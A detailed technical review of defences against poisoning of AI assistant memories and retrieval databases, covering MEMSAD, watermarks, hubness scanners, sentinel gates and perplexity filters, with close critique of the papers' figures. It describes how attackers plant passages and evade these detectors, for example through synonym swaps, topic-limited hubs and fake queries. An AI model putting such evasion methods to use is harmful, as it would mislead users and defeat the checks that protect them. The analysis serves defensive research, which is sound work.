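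The preprint also offers a certificate for individual entries, stating that MEMSAD is certain to flag a planted entry if its similarity to the victim's query exceeds the best clean memory's by two standard deviations of the clean scores plus an allowance for calibration error. This doesn't follow either. Suppose clean memories typically score 0.60 against their own closest queries, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so that the threshold is 0.68. Suppose also that the best clean memory for the victim's query scores only 0.30. A planted entry at 0.50 exceeds it by 0.20, well over the required margin of about 0.12, but isn't flagged because it is below the threshold. The proof assumes that the best clean match for the victim's query scores roughly as high as the threshold. That assumption fails for questions the memory can't yet answer, which are the easiest ones to attack.

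### Tests on synthetic memories

Gowda tested the detector on 1,000 synthetic memories, including reminders, preferences, calendar events and facts, with 50 clean ones for calibration. The attacks were AgentPoison with five planted entries, MINJA with ten and InjecMEM with fifteen. InjecMEM plants entries in a single interaction and words them broadly enough to match many queries. The table gives the percentage of planted entries each defence caught and its false positive rate.

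| Defence | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Pattern-matching rules | 60 | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| Similarity to 16 fixed probe queries | 100 | 7 | 60 | 1 |
| MEMSAD, ordinary calibration | 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Composite | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The attacks planted so few entries that 40% of MINJA's is about four and 20% of InjecMEM's is about three. Other tables in the preprint give MINJA detection rates of 80 or 100%, which Gowda attributes to different sets of planted entries and different calibration. Detection also depends on the encoder. In a test with five planted entries per attack, MEMSAD caught every InjecMEM entry with one encoder and none with another.

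The detector misses AgentPoison's planted entries when the victim's query, which contains the trigger, is missing from the log. A planted entry has a cosine of about 0.45 with the target queries as users normally phrase them, and about 0.78 once they contain the trigger. The combined score can't exceed the highest cosine, so against ordinary queries the entries score at most about 0.45, below the threshold of 0.482. Calibration on queries with the trigger lowered the threshold to 0.432 and gave the detector queries that the entries match closely, so it caught every planted entry. A defender who knew the trigger could instead search the memory for it.

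The low false positive rate is also fragile. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% would lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, or 23 of 1,000 memories. Gowda reports none. That could happen if few of the synthetic memories closely answer the logged queries, in which case the test leaves out the useful memories that MEMSAD is most likely to reject. A separate experiment varied the queries used for calibration and got very different rates:

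| Queries used for calibration | False positives (%) |
|---|---|
| Same subject as real use | 9.0 to 13.8 |
| Half from the same subject | 37.0 |
| Random | 95.4 |
| Different subject | 97.4 |

Clean memories have low similarity to queries on unrelated subjects, so a threshold calibrated on those queries is too low. When users ask about subjects the memories cover, nearly every entry exceeds it. An assistant whose user changes jobs or starts planning a wedding could have a milder version of this problem, unless it recalibrates as the log changes.

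Gowda also compared the two kinds of outlier score. Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the ten nearest neighbours measure how far an entry lies from clean memories. The energy score comes from work on detecting unfamiliar inputs to classifiers, where it measures how weakly an input matches the known classes. Here it combines an entry's cosine similarities to all the logged queries, weighting the largest most heavily, so it is the same kind of score as MEMSAD. The table gives each score's AUC. For AgentPoison, the calibration queries included the trigger.

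| Score | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMSAD | 1.000 | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| Energy score | 0.945 | 0.969 | 0.698 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.533 | 0.786 | 0.534 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.420 | 0.694 | 0.452 |

The distance scores were close to chance on two of the three attacks. On those two, the planted entries looked slightly more typical than the clean ones by Mahalanobis distance. At its usual threshold, Mahalanobis distance caught every planted entry, but only because it also flagged 96.4% of the clean ones. Gowda attributes this to the variety of the memories, but the small reference set may matter just as much. If this test used the same 50 clean memories as the main one, they could cover at most 49 of the 384 directions in which an embedding can vary.

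This looks like the reverse of what Xian and colleagues found, but they worked in a very different setting. Their clean documents came from a few medical collections, and their planted ones had an unusual form. The version of AgentPoison used here also differs from the original. It adds a trigger to what Gowda calls a centroid passage, whereas Chen and colleagues' objective pushed the entries away from ordinary queries. The poor result for Mahalanobis distance may therefore not carry over to the original attack.

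MEMSAD's partial detection rates provide limited protection because an attack may need only one surviving entry. At MINJA's retrieval rate of 14% and five target queries per session, the chance that at least one query has retrieved a planted entry passes 90% in the fourth session, assuming the queries are independent. In a simulation of 20 agents with a shared memory, the planted content reached 90% of them after 14 steps with or without MEMSAD, which had let through four of the five original entries. Lowering the threshold to one standard deviation above the mean stopped the spread, but in a test with 200 memories, that setting flagged 10% of the clean ones.

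GPT-4o-mini did better than any of the embedding scores when asked to read each entry and judge whether it was legitimate. It caught every planted entry in each attack and flagged none of 50 clean ones, taking about 1.2 seconds per entry. Gowda explains that the planted text contained blatant commands, such as orders to override safety checks. The tests therefore show little about how well either the language model or MEMSAD would detect a planted memory that reads like an ordinary fact.

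### How the composite reaches 100%

The composite in the first table caught everything. The preprint gives two versions of it, and both rely mainly on the watermark. The main text describes a weighted vote in which the watermark counts for 50%, the probe queries for 30% and the pattern rules for 20%. An appendix withdraws that description and says the composite rejects an entry if any one of the watermark, MEMSAD or the probe queries flags it.

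A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the memory system adds to every legitimate entry it writes, for example by favouring characters from a secret list. The system rejects any entry without the pattern. In the simulation, the planted entries lacked the pattern, so the watermark alone caught all of them. MINJA, however, gets the assistant to save the planted text through its normal process, which would presumably give that text a valid watermark. Gowda notes that watermarking fails silently in this situation.

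The appendix credits MEMSAD with the composite's perfect score on MINJA for this reason, but the published rates rule that out. MEMSAD caught 40% and the probe queries 7%, so together they caught at most 47%. For InjecMEM, the two could reach at most 80%. Without the watermark, only the 100% on AgentPoison remains, and that comes from the probe queries. Their threshold was chosen to catch at least half of the centroid passages, the kind of text this version of AgentPoison starts from. The composite's reported false positive rate of zero can't be right either, because the probe queries alone flag 1% of clean entries and adding more tests can't lower that.

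### Synonyms and rewriting

An attacker can replace words in a passage with synonyms without moving its embedding far, because encoders learn to place texts with similar meanings close together. If each substitution shifts the embedding by at most ε, then r substitutions shift it by at most r × ε, and neither the suspicion score nor the similarity to the query can change by more than that. Gowda estimates ε at 0.004, so five substitutions change either value by at most about 0.02.

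Gowda tested the detector against an attacker who knew all its settings and had a list of more than 60 synonym pairs. The attacker chose the substitutions that most reduced an entry's suspicion score while keeping it among the retrieved results. With an average of four or five substitutions per entry, all of AgentPoison's and InjecMEM's entries and 80% of MINJA's escaped detection, and the retrieval rate did not change.

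Gowda presents this as a loophole in the theorem, because substituting a synonym jumps from one text to another instead of moving continuously. But the substitution still lowered similarity to the query by 0.01 to 0.02, which was too little for another memory to outrank the planted one. A change of 0.02 can keep an entry from being flagged only if the entry was already within 0.02 of the threshold.

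Many of these entries may have evaded detection even without synonym substitution. With ordinary calibration, MEMSAD missed 100% of AgentPoison's entries, 60% of MINJA's and 80% of InjecMEM's. If the evasion rates count every entry that passed, synonyms added 20 percentage points for MINJA and InjecMEM and nothing for AgentPoison. This reading fits another table in the preprint, which reports results under conditions more favourable to the detector. In that table, synonyms lowered the detection rate from 100% to 80% for MINJA and from 20% to zero for InjecMEM, but left it at 100% for AgentPoison. A chart caption instead describes substitution as pushing a whole set of detected entries below the threshold, which would require nearly all of them to have been just above it. The preprint also reports that MINJA's entries still met the condition for certain detection after substitution, although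 80% of them escaped.

As a partial fix, Gowda adds a test that synonyms do affect. MEMSAD+ counts short character sequences in an entry and compares their frequencies with those in clean memories. It flags the entry if either this difference or the original score is too high. Detection of InjecMEM rose from 20% to 60% for the original entries and from zero to 40% for those with synonyms. Detection of MINJA did not change. The comparison doesn't report false alarms, which an extra test can increase but not reduce. Names, codes and foreign words also change character frequencies, so in a real memory the test would share some of the problems of perplexity.

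Mem0's rewriting stopped the retrieval of AgentPoison's entries, a larger effect than the attacker's synonyms had. Gowda found that the rewriting also cut MINJA's retrieval rate to zero but lowered InjecMEM's only from 7% to 5%, probably because broad, ordinary wording survives a paraphrase. The rewriting took about three seconds per entry, compared with less than a millisecond for the plain store.

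## Screening by how often an entry is retrieved

Counting how often each entry is retrieved can reveal hubs, the entries that come up for an unusually large share of unrelated questions. This can catch fluent entries that a perplexity filter would miss, but it is much less useful against an attacker who targets only one question.

### Natural hubs

Some entries become hubs by accident because embeddings have many dimensions. Suppose each embedding consists of d independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance from an embedding to the centre is d on average, and the squared distance between two embeddings is 2d on average. With d = 1,000, an embedding is typically about 31.6 from the centre and 44.7 from any other embedding, and most distances are close to these values. An entry at the centre would therefore be the nearest neighbour of almost every other entry. With d =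 10, distances vary much more relative to their size, so many entries have neighbours closer than the centre.

In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result for normally distributed embeddings. They found almost nothing near the centre of real collections, which leaves that position free for an attacker. Natural hubs tend to lie somewhat closer to the centre than other entries.

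As some entries come up more often, others disappear from the results. *GICDM* (2026) describes "antihubs", points that are never among the nearest neighbours of any other point, and shows that hubs and antihubs both increase with dimension in random data. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) measures the skewness of retrieval counts, which is near 0 when the counts are distributed symmetrically and rises when a few points have very high counts. As dimension increased, skewness rose from −0.10 to 11.62 for raw random vectors, but only from 0.05 to 0.37 for vectors scaled to length 1. Real text embeddings lie in a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions, so a scan will find hubs even in a clean store that uses cosine similarity.

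### Hubs built on purpose

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, built hubs for systems that search images by text. They slightly altered an ordinary image so that its embedding moved towards the average embedding of 100 sample captions. They then added it to a gallery of 5,000 images and searched with 25,000 captions. The altered image was the top result for 21,136 of them, while the strongest natural hub came first for 102.

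The attack works so well partly because images and captions occupy different regions of the embedding space. Images had an average cosine similarity of 0.311 with their own captions, while a planted image aimed at the centre of the captions reached 0.392 with captions in general, so it matched a typical caption better than the correct image did. When Zhang and colleagues searched a gallery of 200 images with other images, a hub built for the same encoder ranked first for only 5.5% of queries but in the top ten for 87.7%. Text-only stores lack the gap between images and captions, but the passages optimized against Contriever show that hubs are possible there too.

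### How Cisco's scanner works

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner that Cisco released in February 2026. The scanner first chooses a set of queries, using the embeddings of random stored entries and the centres of clusters of entries. The cluster centres help to cover every subject, and the operator can add real user queries. In the main tests, the scanner used 10,000 queries, half of them stored entries and half cluster centres, and retrieved the top 20 results for each.

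If 10,000 queries each retrieve 20 entries from a store of about 5,000, the average entry comes up about 40 times, or for 0.4% of queries. Habler and colleagues expect a planted hub to come up for 20 to 50% of queries or more, which is at least 2,000 times.

When the scanner counts how often an entry is retrieved, it gives more weight to appearances where the entry ranks high or lies close to the query. If the weight were 1 divided by the rank, for example, an entry that came first three times would get 3 points, and one that came tenth ten times would get 1 point. The scanner then scores each entry by how far its weighted count is from the typical count.

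It also measures how widely an entry's appearances are spread across topics. The scanner groups the queries into n clusters and computes

spread = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n

where pᵢ is the share of the entry's appearances that come from cluster i. With four clusters, an entry that comes up ten times in each has a spread of 1. An entry with counts of 38, 1, 1 and 0 has a spread of 0.17. Ordinary entries should have low values because they mostly answer questions on one subject.

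For the 200 most suspicious entries, the scanner then adds random noise to the queries and counts again. An entry that keeps most of its appearances is probably close to the centre of many queries, so high stability raises its suspicion score. The scanner also checks for near-duplicates, in case the attacker has planted several copies. It adds up the results using adjustable weights, which default to 1.0 for the count, 0.3 for spread and 0.2 for stability.

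### Why the scanner uses the median

A common way to score an unusual count is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. But a large outlier raises both the mean and the standard deviation, and so partly hides itself. Using the median avoids this:

score = (count − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between the counts and their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable with a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed.

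Suppose eight entries have counts of 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 300. The mean is 40.5 and the standard deviation is 98.1, so the last entry is only (300 − 40.5) / 98.1 = 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. The median is 3.5 and the MAD is 0.5, so its median-based score is 296.5 / 0.741, or about 400. Raising its count to 3 million would barely change the mean-based score, because one entry among eight cannot lie more than √7, or 2.65, standard deviations above the mean.

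In Cisco's announcement of the scanner, Chang, Habler and Narajala say they chose median-based scores because the usual method, which uses the mean and standard deviation, fails when an index is heavily poisoned. If a store of 5,000 entries contains ten planted entries with the same high retrieval count, and all the clean entries share a lower count, each planted entry is about 22 standard deviations above the mean, which is easy to detect. If a tenth of the store is planted, each planted entry is 3 standard deviations above the mean.

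Using the median doesn't change the order of the entries, however, because both formulas subtract one fixed number from each count and divide by another. The median therefore can't improve a test that ranks entries by count alone and examines the top ten. It matters when an operator uses a fixed threshold or combines the score with other scores.

### Tests with planted hubs

Habler and colleagues planted hubs in three collections of about 5,000 entries each. Food-101 and MS-COCO contain images, and FiQA contains financial text. They based their method on that of Zhang and colleagues and aimed the hubs at 200 queries. The alert budget is the share of the store that a person reviews, starting with the highest scores.

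| Collection | Alert budget | Entries reviewed | Planted hubs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 0.2% | 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 |
| Food-101 | 0.4% | 20 | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| MS-COCO | 0.2% | 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 |
| MS-COCO | 0.4% | 20 | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| FiQA | 0.1% | 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The scanner found 90% of the hubs in the image collections at a budget of 0.2% and all of them at 0.4%. There were so few hubs that missing one lowers the detection rate by 10 percentage points.

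Some other recall claims in the paper can't be right. A chart caption reports 100% recall on the image collections at a budget of 0.1%, but that budget allows only about five alerts, too few to cover ten hubs. The caption also places every hub above the 99.8th percentile. That would put all ten among roughly the ten highest scores, but the main results show one was missing.

On Food-101, ranking entries by retrieval count alone put four hubs in the top five and eight in the top ten. Adding spread to the ranking put hubs in all of the top five and all of the top ten. Planted hubs aimed at all subjects had a spread of 0.92, so the measure suited them well. The full scanner found only nine in the top ten, so its extra checks didn't help here.

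The evidence for the stability check is harder to interpret. Habler and colleagues also built hubs by averaging the embeddings of varied documents. These lost up to 68% of their appearances when noise was added to the queries, compared with less than 4% for the optimized hubs. They conclude that the check catches the averaged hubs. But the scanner flags high stability as suspicious, so losing appearances should make an averaged hub look safer. The noise was also very strong, with a standard deviation of 0.15 per number instead of the default 0.01. In a 512-number embedding, noise of that size is more than three times as long as a query vector of length 1.

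A further test varied the share of planted entries and used only the retrieval count to detect them. The collections included computer code (CodeSearchNet) and medical abstracts (PubMed). The table gives the AUC.

| Share planted | PubMed | CodeSearchNet | FiQA | Food-101 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
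| 10% | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Habler and colleagues attribute the decline to planted entries shifting the baseline. A shifted baseline can't lower the AUC by itself, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. More likely, planted entries displace one another from the 20 places in each result list. If 1,500 of 5,000 entries are planted, they can average at most 133 appearances each over 10,000 queries, a count that many popular clean entries might match.

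Habler and colleagues consider it unlikely that planted entries would make up 10 to 30% of a store, and for a large document store they are probably right. But in an assistant's memory with 100 entries, ten planted ones are enough to reach 10%. Retrieval counts also distinguish hubs less clearly in a small store. If a memory holds 20 entries and the assistant retrieves five for each query, the average entry is retrieved for a quarter of all queries, so even a hub retrieved every time has only four times the average count. Harmless memories, such as a preference for short answers, might come close to that.

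### The audit of a million web passages

Habler and colleagues ran the scanner on one million MS MARCO passages to see how it behaves in a large store without planted hubs. They report that 99% scored below 2.3 and 99.9% below 5.0, and that none of the highest-scoring passages they examined reached 10. The planted hubs in their other tests scored 13 to 17, so they suggest investigating anything above 10.

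The 0.1% budget means reviewing 1,000 passages here, compared with five alerts in the small galleries. The scanner's default labels would create more work because they mark everything above the 99th percentile as high risk, which is about 10,000 passages in a store of this size, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

The gap between 5 and 13 is weak evidence that the scanner would find a hub in this store, because Habler and colleagues planted none in it. They compared clean web passages with hubs in much smaller collections, where the typical count was very different. If the audit also used 10,000 queries with 20 results each, it returned at most 200,000 different passages. At least 800,000 passages then had a count of zero, so the median and the MAD were also zero. The formula would divide by zero unless the scanner substituted a minimum value, which would then affect the scores. A planted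 hub would probably still have an unusually high count, but a threshold of 10 needs testing with hubs in the same store.

### Hubs confined to one topic

An attacker who wants to influence only medical or financial questions can build a hub for that topic alone. Habler and colleagues tested this with ten topic-limited hubs and 15 harmless hubs that came up for all kinds of queries. When they scanned the whole collection and reviewed the top ten entries, they found none of the planted hubs, because harmless ones took all ten places. They found all ten planted hubs when they used only queries from the target topic.

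The full scan separated the planted hubs from clean entries well, with an AUC of 0.995. If the collection held about 5,000 entries, around 25 clean ones ranked above the average planted hub, so a larger budget would have found many of the hubs. The spread measure did not help because these hubs had a spread of only 0.06, similar to that of an ordinary entry on a single subject.

A topic-limited scan works best when the operator knows which topic to check. Food-101 has 101 topics, so reviewing ten alerts for each would mean checking up to 1,010 entries, about a fifth of the gallery.

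Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a defence that lowers the scores of images that come up often for a bank of typical queries. The defence cut the share of captions for which a general hub ranked first from 85.1% to zero. For hubs aimed at captions containing a particular word, the share of those captions fell only from 28.6% to 22.9%, and for hubs aimed at a cluster of related captions, it fell only from 100% to 95.3%. Counting retrievals might still detect the cluster-based hubs, because without the defence they also reached the top ten for 18.4% of the full caption set. The word-based hubs did so for only 0.7%, while the average image in a gallery of that size does so for 0.2%.

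Attackers can also spread an attack across many weaker hubs. Li and colleagues planted vectors near the centres of many clusters, increasing the size of the store by about 1%. Each vector targeted only a small part of the store, but at least one reached the top ten for 46 to 94% of queries, depending on the collection and encoder. The attack assumes the attacker can supply embeddings directly, for example in a ready-made dataset, which is easier than writing text that produces the right embedding.

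Habler and colleagues did not test their scanner against an attacker who knew about it, and they list this as a limitation. Such an attacker could design a hub to be retrieved less often.

### Simulating queries for new entries

A new entry has no retrieval history, so a screen that relies on logs can't evaluate it until users have received it. The defence Zhang and colleagues tested has the same delay unless the operator updates its records after every addition. The alternative is to simulate queries before the entry goes live.

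Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, do this with a fixed set of 5,571 "sentinel" queries, consisting of sample user questions and cluster centres. For each sentinel, the system remembers the similarity of its current tenth result. A new entry's score is the share of sentinels for which it would enter the top ten:

h(d) = (number of sentinels i with sim(d, qᵢ) > τᵢ) / (number of sentinels)

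Here τᵢ is the similarity that entry d must exceed for sentinel qᵢ. Checking the entry and updating the stored similarities together take about 0.9 milliseconds, or 3% of the time needed to add a document.

Pathak and Sharma set the threshold to flag 1% of random documents in a store of 100,000. This gave a threshold of 0.0007, so a document retrieved for about four of the 5,571 sentinel queries can trigger an alert. The threshold caught every general hub whose embedding the attacker could choose freely, and an average of 91% of hubs that the attacker had to write as text with HotFlip. It flagged 1.1% of passages that give definitions or overviews, but 86% of natural hubs. They conclude that the count alone can't separate natural hubs from planted ones, so the operator also has to check where an entry came from.

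Scoring each topic separately brought no improvement in these tests, which seems to contradict Cisco's result. The results may differ because the tests selected alerts differently. A fixed number of alerts can run out before the scan reaches a hub limited to one topic, while a threshold flags every entry above it. Pathak and Sharma also argue that text embeddings are so close together that a hub for one topic attracts queries from others. When they pushed an attack hard to avoid this, the gate caught only about 36% of the hubs, but those hubs came up for just 7% of queries on their own topic. They expect separate scoring to help where a topic is isolated from the rest of the store.

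Simulated queries have to resemble real ones. Li and colleagues found that questions and documents tend to lie in different regions of embedding space. Planted vectors based on public question sets worked better than vectors based on the target store's own contents on at least six of 14 collections. Cisco's main tests used stored entries and cluster centres as queries, so hubs placed among users' questions might be harder to detect with such a scan. Li and colleagues report that filtering stopped some versions of their attack but not others.

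### Entries that never become hubs

A passage written for one question needs to be retrieved only for that question and its paraphrases. If these make up 0.1% of a 10,000-query sample, the passage is retrieved about ten times, well below the average of 40 retrievals per entry in a 5,000-entry store. An entry that is retrieved only when the query contains a trigger is harder still to find. If one query in 100,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one.

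Thornton proposes comparing how often an entry comes up for sensitive and ordinary queries:

QPD = sensitive frequency / (sensitive frequency + ordinary frequency)

An entry returned for 80% of sensitive queries and 20% of ordinary ones scores 0.8. Thornton reports that this score was the most consistent signal across the two collections. But someone has to guess which queries are sensitive, and a genuine guide to recovering a locked account could also score close to 1. Thornton also suggests watching for sudden increases in how often an entry is retrieved, but didn't test this because it requires long-term logs.

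Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, attacked their own gate with sets of ten fluent passages, each set aimed at a single query. Every passage passed the gate, each set filled the top ten results for its query, and the LLM repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targets. They then trained a classifier on everything a defender could compute from the embeddings and sentinels when a batch of documents arrives. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 4.2% of attacks.

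That failure depends on which legitimate documents the attacks are compared with. The classifier separated attacks perfectly from batches of documents in their natural positions. It failed against groups of real embeddings that Pathak and Sharma had moved to positions like those an attack would use, to represent legitimate uploads on obscure subjects. If few real uploads fall in such positions, a filter at entry could do much better than 4.2%.

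They had more success with a monitor that tracks real searches. It flags a recently added group of passages that dominates the results for one query but comes up for few others, since a real new topic should attract a variety of questions. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, it caught every attack at a 1% false positive rate. Attackers could wait until their passages no longer count as recent, target a popular question, or send fake queries to simulate demand. The monitor would also be hard to use on a personal assistant's memory, where many genuine entries are new and only one person's questions retrieve them.

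## Poisoned passages that read naturally

An attacker who wants to mislead a system on one question can skip the token search. Suppose people ask a town's chatbot when the Millbrook library opened, and the correct answer is 1974. The attacker adds the sentence "The Millbrook library opened in 1982, after two years of building work." This is fluent English, and it is similar to the question because it concerns the same library and event. A token search helps when one passage has to match many unrelated questions, or every question that contains a trigger, because no ordinary sentence does that.

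A false statement needn't have a higher perplexity than a true one. If a language model's training data never mentioned the library, the model will assign 1982 and 1974 about the same probability. With a famous fact the difference is larger, but still modest. Suppose a 25-token passage has an average loss of 2.5 (perplexity about 12), and the correct answer is one token with a probability of 0.9. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.8 to the total loss, or 0.27 per token. If the other tokens keep their probabilities, perplexity rises to about 16. In a ten-token window it rises to about 24, still a smaller increase than a rare surname would cause. People often build retrieval systems to supply facts that the model hasn't learned, and for those facts even this difference disappears.

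### PoisonedRAG with and without a token search

The 2024 attack PoisonedRAG showed that such passages take little work to write. GPT-4 wrote the part containing the false answer in about 30 words and needed one to three attempts on average. A second part gets the passage retrieved. In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and puts the target question in front of the false text. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's weights, starts with the question and uses HotFlip to swap tokens, further raising the passage's similarity to the original question.

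Zou and colleagues also tested the false text alone, using Contriever and PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. The table shows the percentage of planted passages that reached the top five and the percentage of questions that got the false answer.

| Planted passage | Natural Questions: retrieved / false answers | HotpotQA: retrieved / false answers | MS MARCO: retrieved / false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
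| False text alone | 48 / 69 | 99 / 100 | 36 / 57 |
| Question, then false text (black-box) | 96 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 89 / 91 |
| Optimized tokens, then false text (white-box) | 100 / 97 | 100 / 94 | 94 / 90 |

The token search improved retrieval by at most five points over the pasted question and never produced more false answers. On HotpotQA it produced fewer, perhaps because HotFlip slightly distorts the meaning of the text, as Zou and colleagues suspect. On Natural Questions, even with the false text alone, an average of 2.4 of the five planted passages reached the top five, which was enough to mislead the model on 69% of questions.

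A larger corpus gave little protection. When Zou and colleagues repeated the black-box attack on 21 million Wikipedia passages, about eight times as many as before, it still produced the false answer for 95% of the targeted Natural Questions queries. Adding millions of passages on other subjects doesn't push the planted ones out of the top five results, because only passages about the same question rank high enough to displace them.

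A simple text match can catch the pasted question, though, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *ADMIT*, which describes an attack on automated fact-checkers. Their attack puts short search phrases in front of the planted passage instead. With Contriever-ms as the retriever, an average of 98% of planted passages reached the top five with these phrases and 84% without them. *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, a 2026 study, found a larger effect on HotpotQA, where removing the question from the planted documents cut the share that reached the top five from 98.7% to 71.0%. Attackers who leave out the question therefore lose some retrievals, but most of their planted passages still reach the top five.

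### What perplexity filters found

Zou and colleagues found that a perplexity filter could catch most PoisonedRAG passages only by also flagging a large share of clean ones. It did slightly better on the white-box version of the attack, as expected if the optimized tokens raise perplexity. Three later papers report AUC values for passages that language models wrote.

In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked a type of retrieval system in which an LLM first turns the documents into a graph of entities and their relations. Their attack falsifies a relation that several questions depend on. If questions about a bridge's age, style and materials all depend on who designed it, one false statement about the designer can mislead the system on all of them. The researchers expected machine-written text to have higher perplexity than human text, and tested passages written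 by GPT-4o and a Llama model.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* concerns "soft failures", in which the system gives a fluent but useless answer. The attacker plants one document per question to suggest that sources disagree or that the matter is too complex to settle, and the model hedges. The perplexity test compared 236 to 275 planted documents with 477 to 495 clean passages on each of three datasets.

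ADMIT plants passages that reverse a fact-checker's verdict. An LLM drafts a passage, the attacker's own fact-checking model judges the claim with that passage among its evidence, and the LLM revises the draft until the verdict changes. In a test on 100 claims, the first draft changed the verdict for 41. The LLM revises by ordinary rewriting, so nothing in the process favours odd tokens. For the perplexity test, Wu and colleagues mixed one planted passage with the nine most relevant clean passages for each claim, which gave 100 planted and 900 clean passages per dataset.

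| Study | Planted text | Named scoring model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Written by GPT-4o | None | 0.53 |
| Liang and colleagues | Written by a Llama model | None | 0.68 |
| *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | Natural Questions | Llama-2-7B | 0.548 |
| *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | HotpotQA | Llama-2-7B | 0.760 |
| *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | FiQA | Llama-2-7B | 0.197 |
| Wu and colleagues | Fact-checking claims | None | 0.23 |

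Even the better results are poor for a filter. Liang and colleagues had to flag 60% of the clean text to catch 80% of the Llama passages.

The values of 0.197 and 0.23 are worse than guessing because the planted text usually had the lower perplexity. On FiQA, planted documents averaged a perplexity of 11.4 and clean ones 20.1, so the planted text was more fluent than the financial posts around it. The usual filter does harm in such cases, and at one threshold the filter Wu and colleagues tested flagged over 60% of clean passages but under 20% of planted ones.

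Flagging unusually low perplexity instead of high would raise the FiQA result to 0.803. But the filter would then remove the best-written passages first, such as a carefully edited explanation of a tax rule, and keep the garbled ones. The change would also lower the HotpotQA result from 0.760 to 0.240, so an operator would have to know in advance which direction suits the store and the attack.

The averages on HotpotQA do not show this difference, since planted documents averaged 13.1 and clean ones 13.3. Given the AUC of 0.760, most clean passages must have scored below the typical planted one, while a few very high scores raised the clean average. On Natural Questions, planted documents scored in a narrow range, with a mean of 12.2 and a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with 29.0 and 101.1 for clean passages. A filter could flag only passages in that range, but the AUC near 0.5 shows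 that clean passages lie on both sides of it, and many probably lie inside it too.

These figures are also somewhat circular, because Llama-2-7B scored the passages and was one of the three models the attack used to produce them. A language model tends to assign high probability to its own writing, so a different scoring model might have given the planted documents somewhat higher perplexities.

### A tokenizer cannot compute perplexity

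The missing names in the table are a more serious problem. Zou and colleagues write that they calculated perplexity with "the cl100k_base model from OpenAI tiktoken". cl100k_base is a tokenizer in the tiktoken software library. It splits text into numbered tokens but doesn't assign them probabilities. Perplexity requires a probability for every token, so cl100k_base alone can't produce it.

Liang and colleagues use the same description and cite the PoisonedRAG paper for the method. Wu and colleagues correctly call cl100k_base a tokenizer, but also say they computed perplexity with it. The three papers may rely on an unnamed language model, or they may report a different quantity, such as one based on token frequency. Most studies of these filters score text with GPT-2 or Llama 2, but both models have their own tokenizers, so neither fits the description.

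Without the scoring model, nobody can reproduce the values 0.53, 0.68 and 0.23 from the papers' text or use them to choose a threshold. The values also shouldn't count as three independent findings, because a mistake in the first method could have carried over to the others. The claim that ADMIT's passages were more fluent than the clean ones depends on the score being a real perplexity.

The general conclusion has better support. When scored with Llama-2-7B, planted documents were hard to separate from clean ones on Natural Questions and appeared more fluent than clean ones on FiQA. In Cheng and colleagues' GPT-2 tests, the whole-text perplexity filter also did worse than guessing on PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions, although other figures in that paper are inconsistent. These results are unsurprising because a PoisonedRAG passage consists of a normal question and a few sentences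 written by GPT-4.

A scoring model newer than GPT-2 or Llama 2 would encode more facts and might assign higher perplexity to some false answers, but it couldn't do this for a company's internal documents or a user's private plans.

### Position and frequency

The other two statistics also provide little evidence of poisoning. A false answer's embedding should lie close to the true one's, so a screen based on embedding position tends to pass both or flag both. PoisonedRAG pastes the question into the passage, which might put it unusually close to the query, but most of ADMIT's passages reached the top five without any prefix.

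Attackers can also avoid the tight groups that cluster filters look for, because one passage is often enough. With ten passages retrieved and a single one planted, ADMIT reversed 44% of GPT-4o's verdicts on general claims and 58% of those by a large Llama 3.3 model. Attackers who plant several passages can vary the wording. PoisonedRAG used GPT-4 to word each passage differently, and a filter for exact duplicates had no effect on the attack. Wu and colleagues found about as much word overlap between pairs of planted passages as between pairs of clean ones. A classifier trained to recognize fake news also labelled nearly all of their planted passages as real.

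Retrieval counts are even less useful for detecting planted passages. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions they had not targeted, a planted passage came up for 0.3% of them in the black-box form of the attack and 0.9% in the white-box form, far too rarely to look like a hub.

### Memories that a language model writes

Clean text in a web corpus varies in origin and style, while planted text may have the uniform style of a language model. An assistant's memory often lacks this contrast because the assistant writes both the true entries and the false ones that an attack such as MINJA gets it to save.

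The planted documents on Natural Questions had a mean perplexity of 12.2 (standard deviation 2.1). If the clean entries in a memory had a mean of 12.0 (standard deviation 2.0), and both groups were normally distributed, the AUC would be about 0.53. Reversing the threshold would no longer help, because the planted entries would be no more fluent than the rest. A difference might remain if the system stores some text word for word, but then a user's hurried notes would probably stand out more than the attacker's prose.

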